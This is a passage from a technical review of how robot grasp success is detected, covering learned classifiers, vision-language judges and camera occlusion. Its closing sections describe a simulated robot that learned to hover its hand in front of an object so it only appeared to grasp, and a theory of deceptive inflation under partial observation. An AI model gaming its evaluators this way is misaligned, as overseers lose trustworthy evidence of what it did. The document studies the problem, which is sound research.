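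Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy. In a simulated task, an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The cylinder ended an average of 0.25 from the target with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. A policy trained with the true yes-or-no success signal did worse than VICE, at 0.17, probably because VICE's score rises as the cylinder gets closer, which guides the policy before it first succeeds. But VICE needed 10,000 success examples for this task, and its training method needed far more practice than is convenient on a real robot.

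### Asking a person about the most convincing images

Singh and colleagues reduced both problems by switching to a form of reinforcement learning that reuses stored experience and by having a person label a few of the robot's own images during training. At fixed intervals, the program showed the person the highest-scoring image since the last query and asked whether it showed a success.

A common alternative is to request labels for the images on which the classifier is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well. Because the policy is trained to get high scores, the false successes that matter most are usually among the highest-scoring images, and the classifier can be less accurate on the rest.

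The experiments compared the questions alone, VICE alone and the two together. Training for each task started with 80 images of success, and the person answered 25 to 75 questions over one and a half to four hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions | VICE | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
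| Book onto shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The combination was the only method that worked on all three tasks, though ten trials are too few to compare 60% with 100% precisely. None of the three tasks required the robot to grasp anything. In a simulated task where the robot had to pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 cm above the table, the combination again did much better than the other methods, and the fixed classifier failed in most of its five runs.

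In the combined method, only a "yes" changes the training set, because every state the policy reaches already counts as a failure. A "yes" adds the image to the successes too, so it is in both groups. This has little effect on its ideal score, because there are far fewer successes than stored states. An image that appears once among 81 successes and once among 6,200 stored states has e = 1/81 and q = 1/6,200, which gives an ideal score of about 0.99.

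### When real successes count as failures

The conflict grows as the policy improves, because many of its states are then successes. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, point out that the classifier is still trained to separate these successes from the person's examples, although both show the completed task. It may learn to tell them apart by irrelevant details, such as the lighting, and so give a low reward whatever the policy does.

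Even with a perfect classifier, training can push a policy away from a reliable method. Suppose the examples show ten kinds of grasp equally often, and the policy always uses one of them successfully. That grasp has e = 0.1 and q = 1, so its ideal score is only 0.09, while the nine unused grasps each score 1. Training therefore pushes the policy away from the grasp it uses.

Xu and Denil's solution is to treat the policy's states as unlabelled, a mixture of successes and failures in unknown positions. If a share η of them are successes, the loss becomes

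ηS₁ + U₀ − ηS₀

S₁ is the average loss on the success examples when they are labelled as successes, and S₀ is the average loss on the same examples when they are labelled as failures. U₀ is the average loss on the policy's states when all of them are labelled as failures, which wrongly penalises high scores for real successes. Subtracting ηS₀ removes this wrong penalty, provided that the examples look like the policy's own successes. A large network can push U₀ − ηS₀ below zero by memorising its training images, so Xu and Denil put a lower limit on it.

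The method also needs a value for η. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which uses the same kind of loss, sets it to 0.5 throughout. As a policy learns, the real share of successes starts near zero and rises, so a fixed value will be wrong for much of the training. If η is too high, the loss penalises high scores on real failures too little, and false successes can return.

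Classifiers can also cause trouble early in training, before the policy has ever succeeded. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) show that a VICE-style classifier may score almost every state on the way to the goal near zero, so the policy has no signal to guide it. Common ways of smoothing the classifier can lead the policy to the wrong place.

Li and colleagues' alternative trains two copies of the classifier for each state it scores, one with that state added as a success and one with it added as a failure, and compares how well each copy fits the added label. Both labels fit an unfamiliar state equally well, so its score is 0.5. If the classifier could treat each state separately, a state that the policy had visited n times without success would score 1/(n + 2), or 0.1 after eight visits. Scoring unfamiliar states higher encourages the policy to explore, but it also rewards unfamiliar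 failures until the robot has visited them often enough. Training two copies for every state would be very slow, so they use a faster approximation.

PAKT avoids these problems by freezing its classifier before reinforcement learning starts. Real successes are never added to the training set as failures, and the reward keeps the same meaning throughout. But the classifier also can't learn from new false successes, so the system relies on the difficult failures collected beforehand and on the person supervising the robot.

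### One detector for twelve tasks

The drop test used for QT-Opt can show that a robot picked something up, but not whether it was a carrot or a sausage. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) extended the system to 12 tasks and therefore replaced the test with a trained detector. The tasks were lifting any object, lifting each of seven particular objects, and four kinds of placing. A single network received the last image of an episode and a task number, and estimated the probability that the robot had completed that task.

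People without technical training could define a task by recording examples of the desired outcome and of near misses, such as food beside a plate rather than on it. They recorded success and failure videos in pairs, keeping the background, bins and other objects the same and their hands in view in both. Otherwise the network might have learned to associate a hand or a particular bin with success.

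The first version of the detector made mistakes once the robots started work, because the lighting and background changed and the robots reached new situations. The team kept labelling such images by hand and retraining the detector, and eventually had about 5,000 labelled images per task. This is slower than VICE, but a real success enters the training set as a failure only if a person mislabels it.

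A detector for many tasks can also identify successes at one task in episodes recorded for another. The robots had tried to lift a toy sausage 5,400 times and succeeded 800 times. The detector found another 11,200 sausage lifts among some 750,000 episodes in which the task had been to lift any object. A policy trained on all 12,000 successes and the 4,600 failures from the sausage task lifted the sausage in 3% of attempts. The full system, which also learned from the other tasks and their failures, lifted it in 39% of attempts. It succeeded in 89% of attempts at the easier task of lifting any object.

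Searching for a rare outcome in so much data requires a very low false positive rate. If the detector had accepted 1% of the failures, about 7,500 of the 11,200 sausage lifts would have been false positives.

### Cloth, paper and other soft objects

A camera is useful even for checking an ordinary grasp, because a soft object such as a tissue or a thin shirt hardly changes the finger gap or the force reading. *Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification*, presented at a 2025 workshop by Amargant, Hönig and Vincze, describes a detector built at TU Wien for robots with a camera in the head and none on the gripper. One network finds the gripper in the image and crops the picture around it, which removes most of the background. A second network, ResNet-18, then classifies the gripper as holding something or empty.

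The team trained both networks on 12,000 computer-generated images of a Toyota household robot in cluttered rooms, then tested them on 518 real photographs. The complete detector was right on 86.7% of photographs with rigid objects, 82.9% of those with soft objects and 74.7% of those with an empty gripper. The first network located the gripper in at least 94% of the photographs of each kind.

A high score from this detector means an empty gripper. For the real photographs, Amargant and colleagues lowered the threshold for "empty" from 0.5 to 0.15, which reduces false successes but increases missed ones. The detector still classified 40 of 158 empty grippers as full. If it scored a policy that succeeds in 20% of attempts, fewer than half of the successes it reported would be real. It could be more useful alongside a finger-gap sensor, because the gripper was fully closed in the empty photographs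 and a gap reading can distinguish that from a grasp of anything thick.

The team also gave the photographs to GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from 2024 that was not specifically trained for the task. It was much better at recognising empty grippers, at 95.0%, but slightly worse with soft objects, at 78.1%. Of its 46 errors on soft objects, 33 involved a few items such as a black glove, a T-shirt and a hat, which have a uniform texture and lose their usual shape in a gripper. Amargant and colleagues suggest that the model's answers depended on whether it could recognise an object rather than on whether anything was between the fingers.

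## Vision-language models as general judges of success

An image classifier trained to detect success at one task can't judge another. MT-Opt's detector covered twelve tasks, but it received each task as a number, so a thirteenth would have needed new labels and more training. A vision-language model receives the task as a written instruction, and it has already learned what a mug or a drawer looks like from a large collection of images and text. The same model can therefore judge attempts to move a toy monkey and to open a drawer. However, its accuracy varies widely between robots, and a wrong answer can come with a high score.

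### From instruction and frames to a score

The model's input is the instruction and some frames from the episode. Few systems use every frame, because each one adds computation. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a detector that receives ten frames evenly spaced across the attempt, plus the last frame from any other camera. The earlier frames help because a final image can show a block in a bowl but not whether the robot put it there. For labs and robots absent from its training data, the detector's AUROC was 0.890 with ten frames and 0.776 with only the last.

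The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each frame into a series of similar units. It then computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns these logits into probabilities for the next token of its answer.

The simplest way to judge success with a vision-language model is to ask it whether the robot succeeded and take its written yes or no, as SuccessVQA did in 2023. The written answer includes no confidence score, so users can't make the test stricter by raising a threshold.

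Lee and colleagues ask for a rating instead. Their RoboReward models receive the video of a whole episode and answer with a number:

- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
- 2: there is a small change towards the goal.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement is missing.
- 4: only one minor requirement is missing.
- 5: the final state meets every requirement.

Another option is to read the probability of an answer token and ignore what the model would write. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show a model the video with a statement that the robot completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. The score is

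r = log p("True" | video, instruction)

Chen and colleagues argue that small open models are better at understanding video than at writing numbers. An older method asks a model to write a progress percentage for each frame in a shuffled set. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the rank correlation between those percentages and the true frame order was 0.22 on successful episodes from 33 datasets. TOPReward reached 0.87 with the same model, but it also kept the frames in order, so the two methods differed in more than how they got a progress estimate from the model. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, TOPReward scored 0.43 and the written percentages scored 0.57. Chen and colleagues suspect that TOPReward did worse there because Google's interface adds chat formatting to every prompt, since similar formatting also hurt the open models.

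RoboJev compares two answer tokens. If z₁ is the logit for "true" and z₀ the logit for "false", the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(z₁ + b₁) − (z₀ + b₀)] / T))

The constants b₁, b₀ and T calibrate the score so that about 80% of the episodes with a score of 0.8 are successes. Chen fitted them on episodes kept out of training. Both b₁ and b₀ are close to zero and T is 0.9, so the correction is small. If z₁ exceeds z₀ by 2, p is 0.90 instead of 0.88.

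In Robometer, Liang and colleagues add small networks that convert the vision-language model's internal state at each frame into a progress score and a success probability. When Robometer is used to train a robot, an episode ends as a success once the success probability for the latest frame exceeds 0.6. RoboReward doesn't output a success probability, so for comparison they ended its episodes at a rating of 5.

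### Making failures out of successes

A model can't learn to recognise failures from successes alone, but large robot datasets contain few failures. People record most of these datasets by steering a robot through tasks for a policy to copy, so failed demonstrations are of little use. Lee and colleagues took most of their episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, and counted all of those episodes as successes. A model trained only on these could get a perfect score by always answering 5.

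The first remedy is to keep the video and change the instruction. Suppose a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction had been to put the pepper on the shelf, the same video would show partial progress, because the robot moved the pepper. If the instruction had been to clean the pot, the video would get a rating of 1. Language models write these alternative instructions, and a vision-language model then discards examples whose rating doesn't fit the scale. Because the same video now appears with several ratings, the model being trained has to use the instruction to rate it correctly.

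The second remedy keeps the instruction but cuts the video short. An episode that stops while the gripper is still carrying the pepper shows an unfinished task. Together, the two remedies produced 54,135 examples for training and testing.

Neither relabelling nor shortening a video produces an example of a failed grasp, such as a gripper closing beside the object or a mug slipping out during the lift. In a relabelled video, the robot competently does something the new instruction didn't ask for, and a shortened video stops before anything has gone wrong. For examples of grasping failures, Lee and colleagues relied on RoboArena, a set of policy tests on one type of robot in which people scored each attempt.

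They measured the value of the artificial failures by leaving them out. The table gives their smaller model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its ratings and the correct ones.

| Training data | Error on whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures greatly improved results on the benchmark as a whole but barely changed them on RoboArena's natural failures. Lee and colleagues conclude that a general judge needs the variety that artificial failures provide. However, most of the benchmark's other failures were made by the same relabelling and cutting, so part of the gain may only reflect the similarity between the training and test data. The experiment does not establish whether artificial failures help a model recognise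 a real dropped object on an unfamiliar robot.

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real failed grasps by changing the robot's actions in a simulator. In some episodes the gripper reaches the object but never closes, and in others it closes slightly to one side. For videos of real robots, *Guardian* too rewrites the instruction, or it replaces the final image with the first so that nothing seems to have happened. The training set has about 20,000 examples of robot actions and 11,000 of written plans, roughly half of them correct.

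On three sets of real episodes, training on both the simulated examples and the real videos raised accuracy from 0.65 to 0.78, 0.73 to 0.83 and 0.75 to 0.85. Training on either one alone gave uneven results and sometimes made the model worse.

The first two pairs of figures average the model's judgements of plans and actions, while the third set of episodes tests only actions. For actions alone, Guardian's accuracy was 0.77 on the test set in which a real arm ran a policy and people labelled each step. GPT-4o, which had no such training, also scored 0.77. In one error on this set, Guardian classified a grasp as successful when the gripper had missed a plate. This may be partly because none of the failures made from real videos shows a near miss of this kind.

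### What helps a judge, and what it does for the robot

Guardian compares images from before and after an action. Its average accuracy on actions rose from 0.72 to 0.83 when it received images from several cameras, each fed in separately. When Pacaud and colleagues instead tiled the views into a single picture, as some earlier detectors had done, accuracy reached only 0.74, probably because tiling leaves less detail per view.

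Guardian also writes out its reasoning before it answers. This raised accuracy on actions from 0.80 to 0.83, but increased the time per judgement from 0.68 to 4.3 seconds. A version that was trained to write out its reasoning, but gave only the answer after training, reached 0.81 without the added delay.

To test how much such a judge helps a robot, Pacaud and colleagues used Guardian to check each plan and each step on a real arm and trigger up to three retries. The arm put food in a box, sorted fruit onto plates and stacked cups. In half of the trials, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for a wrong one. The table gives totals across the three tasks.

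| Judge | Normal trials | Trials with interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Even the untrained judge helped a lot when failures were frequent. In normal trials it was slightly harmful overall, most likely because it sometimes made the robot repeat a step that had already worked.

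### RoboReward's benchmark and robot trials

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. A person had checked every rating against the video. These were some of the results in January 2026:

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |

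The labels 8B and 4B mean 8 billion and 4 billion adjustable parameters. If all five ratings were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The best models did clearly better than that, but were still off by at least one point on many episodes.

The models' errors also varied widely between robots and scenes, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of episodes and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B came first overall, yet its error was 1.39 on episodes from a two-armed robot in Tokyo. A laboratory therefore can't assume that the model ranked first overall will judge its own robot accurately.

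Average error is also a poor measure of false successes. A model that rated every near miss 5 instead of 4 would be off by only one point each time. But if a rating of 5 ends the episode and counts as a success, each of those errors is a false success.

Lee and colleagues then used three sources of reward to train a real arm on two tasks. One was a person, who gave 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The other two, RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (a Google DeepMind model for robotics), rated each episode from 1 to 5 when it ended. Neither set-up had appeared in RoboReward's training data. Each policy trained for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, and then made 20 attempts.

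| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

This ranking matches the benchmark and fits the link between accuracy and training results that Lee and colleagues had found in simulation. On the monkey task, the only one that needed a grasp, the policy trained with RoboReward succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts and the one trained with Gemini in 2, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. The gap between RoboReward and human scoring, 10 successes against 15, is less certain with so few attempts. Human scoring still gave the best policy on both tasks, but somebody had to score every training episode.

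### Learning by comparing attempts

Failed attempts can be hard to score consistently. If a robot carries a marker almost to a cup and then drops it, one person may call that 70% progress and another 20%, but both would agree that an attempt that ends with the marker in the cup is better. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer partly on such comparisons, which let them use large numbers of failed attempts that nobody had scored.

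During training, the model sees an instruction and two videos and estimates the probability that the first one shows the better attempt. The pairs come from three sources:

- Two attempts at the same task, one of which went better.
- An attempt at the requested task and an attempt at a different one.
- A successful attempt and a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

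Each video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The total loss adds three parts,

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

L_pref penalises picking the worse video, L_prog penalises errors in the progress score, and L_succ penalises errors in the success probability. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T. The training set has over a million episodes, which cover 21 types of robot and include some of people doing tasks by hand.

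The comparisons made the model much better at distinguishing success from failure. Liang and colleagues trained one version on progress alone and tested it on unfamiliar robots and rooms. Its scores rose steadily through successful episodes, with a correlation of 0.93 between score and time, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the final score averaged only 0.08 higher for successes than for failures. Adding comparisons increased this gap to 0.24, and including failed attempts among them increased it to 0.32. The correlation with time barely changed, at 0.95 and 0.94, so a test using only successful episodes would not have revealed the improvement.

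Telling a better attempt from a worse one remained harder than telling tasks apart. Given two unfamiliar videos, Robometer chose the right one 97.6% of the time when they showed different tasks and 82.5% when they showed better and worse attempts at the same task.

A direct comparison with RoboReward supports Robometer's training method. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, its error on RoboReward's benchmark was 0.75, while the RoboReward model of the same size had an error of 0.85.

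The 0.6 threshold also worked well when a real arm was trained to put a bowl on the table. Robometer reported 18 successes, all of them correct, whereas RoboReward reported 51, of which 45 were false, largely because it gave high scores for handling something other than the requested bowl. However, this run covered only one task in one room. In a separate test on 100 recorded episodes of seven tasks, Liang and colleagues combined Robometer's success probability with a check for stalled or falling progress. Averaged over the tasks, the combination still accepted 23% of failures and rejected 30% of successes. They point out that the model has no access to contact forces or the stability of a grasp, so it can detect a bad grip only once the result is visible.

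### Detecting success without reward training

TOPReward needs no robot training data. To detect success, Chen and colleagues extend the single-token score in two ways. They calculate log p("True") − log p("False") for successively longer parts of the video, and measure how much this difference grows between the first three parts and the last three. They also ask the model directly whether the robot completed the task, and calculate log p("Yes") − log p("No") for the whole video. The final score weights the two results equally.

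On 279 episodes, 150 of them successful, TOPReward reached an AUROC of 0.965 with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 0.939 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Robometer's trained success output reached 0.930. TOPReward's result is strong for a method without reward training, but it also had the advantage of larger models, since Robometer has only 4 billion parameters. The difference between 0.939 and 0.930 is too small to mean much on 279 episodes.

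The scores aren't usable as probabilities. For 150 successful episodes with the right instruction, log p("True") averaged −1.68, a probability of about 0.19. With instructions from other tasks, the average fell to −5.04, or about 0.006. The model separates the two cases well, but anyone who read 0.19 as a 19% chance of success would reject most of the real successes. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, but a robot that has to decide when to stop needs a threshold, and choosing one requires some labelled episodes.

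### Tuning a judge for one robot

Chen's RoboJev starts from JEV-27B-VL, an open 27-billion-parameter model already suited to true-or-false decisions. Chen trained it further on 52,598 robot episodes. Other models, mainly GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, labeled about a fifth of these episodes. For these, Chen required the models to agree confidently, which removes many labeling errors but not those the models share.

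RoboJev is cheap enough to judge every episode of a large experiment. One H100, a data-centre graphics processor, takes a median of 0.26 seconds to judge an episode. At a rental price of $2.69 an hour, that is about 19 cents per thousand episodes, not counting video storage and decoding. Judging the 580,000 attempts in QT-Opt's dataset would take about 41 hours and cost roughly $110.

The extra training improved RoboJev's results on the robot it was meant for. The table compares RoboJev with the untuned model on identical inputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector recognises.

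| Test episodes | Measure | Untuned model | RoboJev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 from the SO-101, a small low-cost arm | AUROC | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| 459 from unseen labs and robots | AUROC | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 79.4% | 78.2% |

On unseen labs and robots, the tuned model was no better than the untuned one. The small drop in AUROC could be chance, but the 95% interval for the difference, −0.022 to 0.003, rules out any substantial gain. Most of what the model learned from those 52,598 episodes seems to have been specific to familiar robots and tasks. Similarly, on 80 SO-101 episodes of two tasks that Chen had withheld from training, RoboJev judged 74 correctly and the untuned model 73.

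Tuning can also damage a general model. Chen limited the damage with a penalty that kept RoboJev's answers on part of the training data close to the original model's. A version without the penalty had an AUROC of only 0.847 on the unseen labs, though Chen trained each version just once. It makes sense for a laboratory with a new robot to test an untuned model first and tune it only with labelled episodes from that robot.

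RoboJev was also less well calibrated on the unseen labs. The average gap between its predicted probability and the actual success rate was 0.15 there, up from 0.03 on the SO-101, and its probabilities were often too low.

Chen compares scores with and without the overhead and wrist cameras for only two SO-101 clips. The episodes from unseen labs had only one view each. The extra views raised the score of a successful SO-101 clip from 0.988 to 0.995 and lowered that of a failed one from 0.026 to 0.022. RoboJev had already judged both clips correctly without those views, so this comparison shows almost nothing about harder cases. Guardian's comparison is much better evidence that more cameras help.

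Some videos don't show clearly whether the robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and that person could not determine the outcome of 65. RoboJev was right on 126 of the other 135 (93.3%). This accuracy figure excludes the 65 unclear videos, although RoboJev produces a probability for those as well.

### Why scores from different tests can't be ranked

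TOPReward's AUROC of 0.939 looks better than RoboJev's 0.890. But the two numbers come from different episodes, and Robometer's results show how much that matters:

| Test episodes | Robometer | Other detector |
|---|---|---|
| 279 used for TOPReward | 0.930 | TOPReward: 0.939 and 0.965 |
| 459 from unseen labs and robots | 0.818 | RoboJev: 0.890 |
| 268 from the SO-101 | 0.777 | RoboJev: 0.993 |

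The same Robometer model scores 0.11 lower on the second set than on the first, a larger difference than the one between TOPReward and RoboJev. Ranking the two by their lead over Robometer would put RoboJev first instead, because it leads by 0.07 on the unseen labs, while TOPReward leads by 0.01 to 0.04 on its own set. That comparison isn't reliable either, since Robometer may suit one set better than the other. A reliable ranking would require testing both detectors on the same episodes.

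One reason for such swings is that the mix of failures varies. A detector can easily reject an episode in which the arm never reached the object but may struggle when the object slipped out at the last moment. The drawer-opening test in CriticHack showed how much changing only the type of failure can lower a score.

The choice of measure can also change the result. On the unseen labs, Robometer usually ranked successes above failures (AUROC 0.818), but its balanced accuracy was 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, because Chen used a threshold of 0.5 that evidently didn't suit it there. GPT-5 mini came second on RoboReward's benchmark, where it gave one rating per episode, but it caught only 20% of failures when Liang and colleagues had it score progress frame by frame and looked for stalls and drops.

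Small choices in the set-up matter too. Chen and colleagues, who developed TOPReward, found that it tracked progress through successful episodes better than Robometer, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.86. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, found the reverse, with correlations of 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer. Both teams ran TOPReward on the same 8-billion-parameter model, but they used different episodes and calculated the correlation slightly differently. Prompt formatting may explain part of the reversal, since TOPReward is sensitive to it.

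## Occlusion and the hand that only appeared to grasp

Image classifiers and vision-language models judge grasps, which are three-dimensional events, from flat images. This is difficult because whether a robot holds an object depends on the contact between its fingertips and the object, and the fingers hide that contact as they close. The more fully they wrap around a small object, the less of it stays in view. An image of a good grasp may therefore show little more than a closed hand, and an image of a hand in front of an object it isn't touching can look much the same.

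### How a small gripper covers a larger object

In the simplest model of a camera, an object's width in the image is

w′ = f w / Z

where w is the object's real width, Z is its distance from the camera, and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose that f is 600, which is reasonable for a small camera. An object 6 cm wide at a distance of 1 m is then 600 × 0.06 / 1 = 36 pixels wide in the image. A gripper 3 cm wide at a distance of 0.5 m is also 600 × 0.03 / 0.5 = 36 pixels wide. If the two line up, the gripper hides the object's full width, although it is half as wide and half a metre away from it.

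An evaluator who knows the gripper's real size might notice that it looks twice as large as it should. This size difference almost disappears in a near miss. If a 6 cm wide gripper stops 5 cm in front of the object, it appears 37.9 pixels wide instead of the 36 it would be at the object's distance. A person or a neural network would have to notice a difference of about 2 pixels to detect the gap. A second camera, viewing from the side at the same distance of 1 m, shows the gap as 600 × 0.05 / 1 = 30 pixels of empty space.

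These numbers arise because a single image shows movement in depth much less clearly than movement to the side. Moving the gripper sideways by a small distance d shifts its image by fd/Z pixels, but moving it the same distance towards the camera changes its image width by only about fwd/Z² pixels. The ratio of the second change to the first is w/Z, which is 0.06 here, so an error in depth changes the image about 17 times less than an equal error to the side.

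The second camera doesn't have to be at a right angle to the first. If their lines of sight differ by θ, a gap g along the first camera's line of sight looks about g sin θ wide to the second. At 30 degrees, the 5 cm gap takes up 15 pixels, but at 10 degrees it takes up only 5. Two cameras mounted close together therefore add little unless the detector can measure small differences between their images.

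Overlap in the image is also ambiguous. If the gripper hides the object, the gripper must be closer to the camera, but the overlap doesn't show how much closer. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which a cube standing on another can look much like a cube standing behind it.

A side view can also fail, because a camera that looks along the direction in which the fingers close may show only the outside of one finger. A wrist camera moves with the gripper and usually has a good view between the fingers, but a large object can fill its image and hide everything else.

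Movement gives better evidence of a grasp than a still image. When the robot lifts an object, the object rises with the hand. If the hand was only in front of it, the object stays on the table and comes back into view, unless the hand moves along the camera's line of sight. A success rule that requires a visible lift is therefore less likely to count a false grasp than one that accepts a closed hand over an object. QT-Opt's drop test avoided the problem by moving the arm out of the picture before judging the grasp.

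### What OpenAI reported in 2017

The best-known example of a robot exploiting a camera's view comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about joint research with DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the robot came closer to the goal. A reward model learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning trained a policy to increase the learned reward.

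A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that, in the post's words, it "only appeared to be grasping it". The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the human evaluators to judge depth. The post doesn't mention any change to the camera or the learning method.

OpenAI published an animation of the behaviour but no figures for how often it occurred, how many comparisons led to it, or how well the robot grasped after the researchers added the lines. The case shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is.

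Later accounts have changed some of the details. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions the case briefly, as one in which evaluators misread the movement of a simulated robot hand. A student project at Stanford University credits it to the research paper instead of the blog post and describes "significant levels" of reward hacking, although OpenAI described only one example. The evaluators in 2017 were people, and none of these accounts involves an image classifier or a vision-language model.

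### How comparisons become a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method behind the post. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one, marks them as equally good, or marks them as impossible to compare. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a reward, and the program adds these up. If the totals for the two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

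P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the reward model to bring these predictions closer to people's choices, using the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. If they are equal, it is 50%, and if the first is larger by 1, it is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the 73% to 71%.

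Learning from comparisons takes much less human time than scoring every episode. In simulated tasks such as walking and balancing, 700 comparisons were enough to train policies that did nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

The same efficiency can also spread a mistake. Suppose evaluators compare three kinds of clip: a visible miss, a real grasp in which the hand covers the object, and a hand hovering in front of the object. If they prefer a covered object to a visible miss 90% of the time, the reward model learns to score it higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, ignoring the allowance for random answers. If they can't distinguish the real grasp from the hovering hand, they choose each about half the time, and the learned difference in score is zero. The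 policy then earns the same reward for both, and hovering is much easier to learn.

More comparisons of this kind would only make the reward model reproduce the evaluators' mistake more exactly. Giving the model the hand's true position wouldn't solve the problem either. The model could then distinguish the two cases, but its training labels would still come from people who saw only the video.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), the DeepMind team's own post, describes another failure of the same system, which occurred when people stopped giving feedback early in training. The policy later reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model sometimes overestimated their value. In Pong, the policy learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win points. People can correct this kind of error by continuing to give feedback, because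 anyone watching the game can see that nobody is scoring, whereas in the grasping case the feedback itself was wrong.

### When evaluators see only part of the scene

Lang and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of this situation. Their evaluator sees only part of an episode, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers episodes that seem better according to that belief. The theory compares an episode's true value with its apparent value, which is the value the evaluator expects after seeing the available images or messages.

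If the apparent value is higher than the true value, the difference is the overestimation error. If it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. In each case the other error is zero. Averaged over a policy's episodes,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

For example, suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Evaluators can't see behind the hand, so they give an attempt 0.8 whenever the hand covers the object, perhaps because about 80% of such attempts were real grasps early in training. A policy that tries to grasp the object succeeds 60% of the time. The hand covers the object in every success, and evaluators can see every failure and score it 0, so the policy averages 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A second policy always hovers the hand in front of the object and gets 0.8 every time without grasping anything.

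A third policy grasps the object and then turns its wrist to show the object to the camera. The extra movement causes more drops, which reduces the policy's success rate to 55%, but evaluators can see every success and give it full credit.

| Policy | True value | Overestimation | Underestimation | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps normally | 0.60 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Hovers | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
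| Grasps and shows | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

Training on the evaluators' judgements favours hovering, which is the worst of the three. Lang and colleagues call this kind of failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if evaluators overestimate it more on average and its apparent value is at least as high. Like "reward hacking", the term doesn't imply intent.

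The other failure is overjustification, in which a policy gives up some true value to make a better impression. Formally, the policy has a lower true value than the reference policy, and evaluators underestimate it less. With normal grasping as the reference, the policy that shows the object meets this definition because it reduces the underestimation from 0.12 to 0 but succeeds less often. Hovering also technically meets the definition, because evaluators never underestimate it, although it isn't overjustification in the ordinary sense of the word.

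The main theorem applies when the policy with the highest apparent value is not the best policy. Compared with the best policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above. The chosen policy has a lower true value and an apparent value at least as high, so overestimation minus underestimation must be larger for it. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and observations without random noise, and it doesn't predict how often either failure will occur.

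Evaluators can encourage the robot to show the object by giving less credit when the object is covered, but this doesn't make normal grasping earn more than hovering. If a covered object gets credit c, normal grasping earns 0.6c and hovering earns c, so hovering earns more for any c above zero because it never fails visibly. Showing the object earns 0.55 whatever c is, which is the highest reward of the three once c falls below 0.55. For a robotics laboratory, losing 5 percentage points of success to get a trustworthy signal may be worthwhile, even though the theory counts it as a failure.

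The example also assumes that evaluators keep giving a credit of 0.8 as the policy changes. If they learned that the robot now hovered every time, they would presumably reduce the credit to zero. Lang and colleagues point out that apparent and true values would agree on average if evaluators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, but consider this unrealistic.

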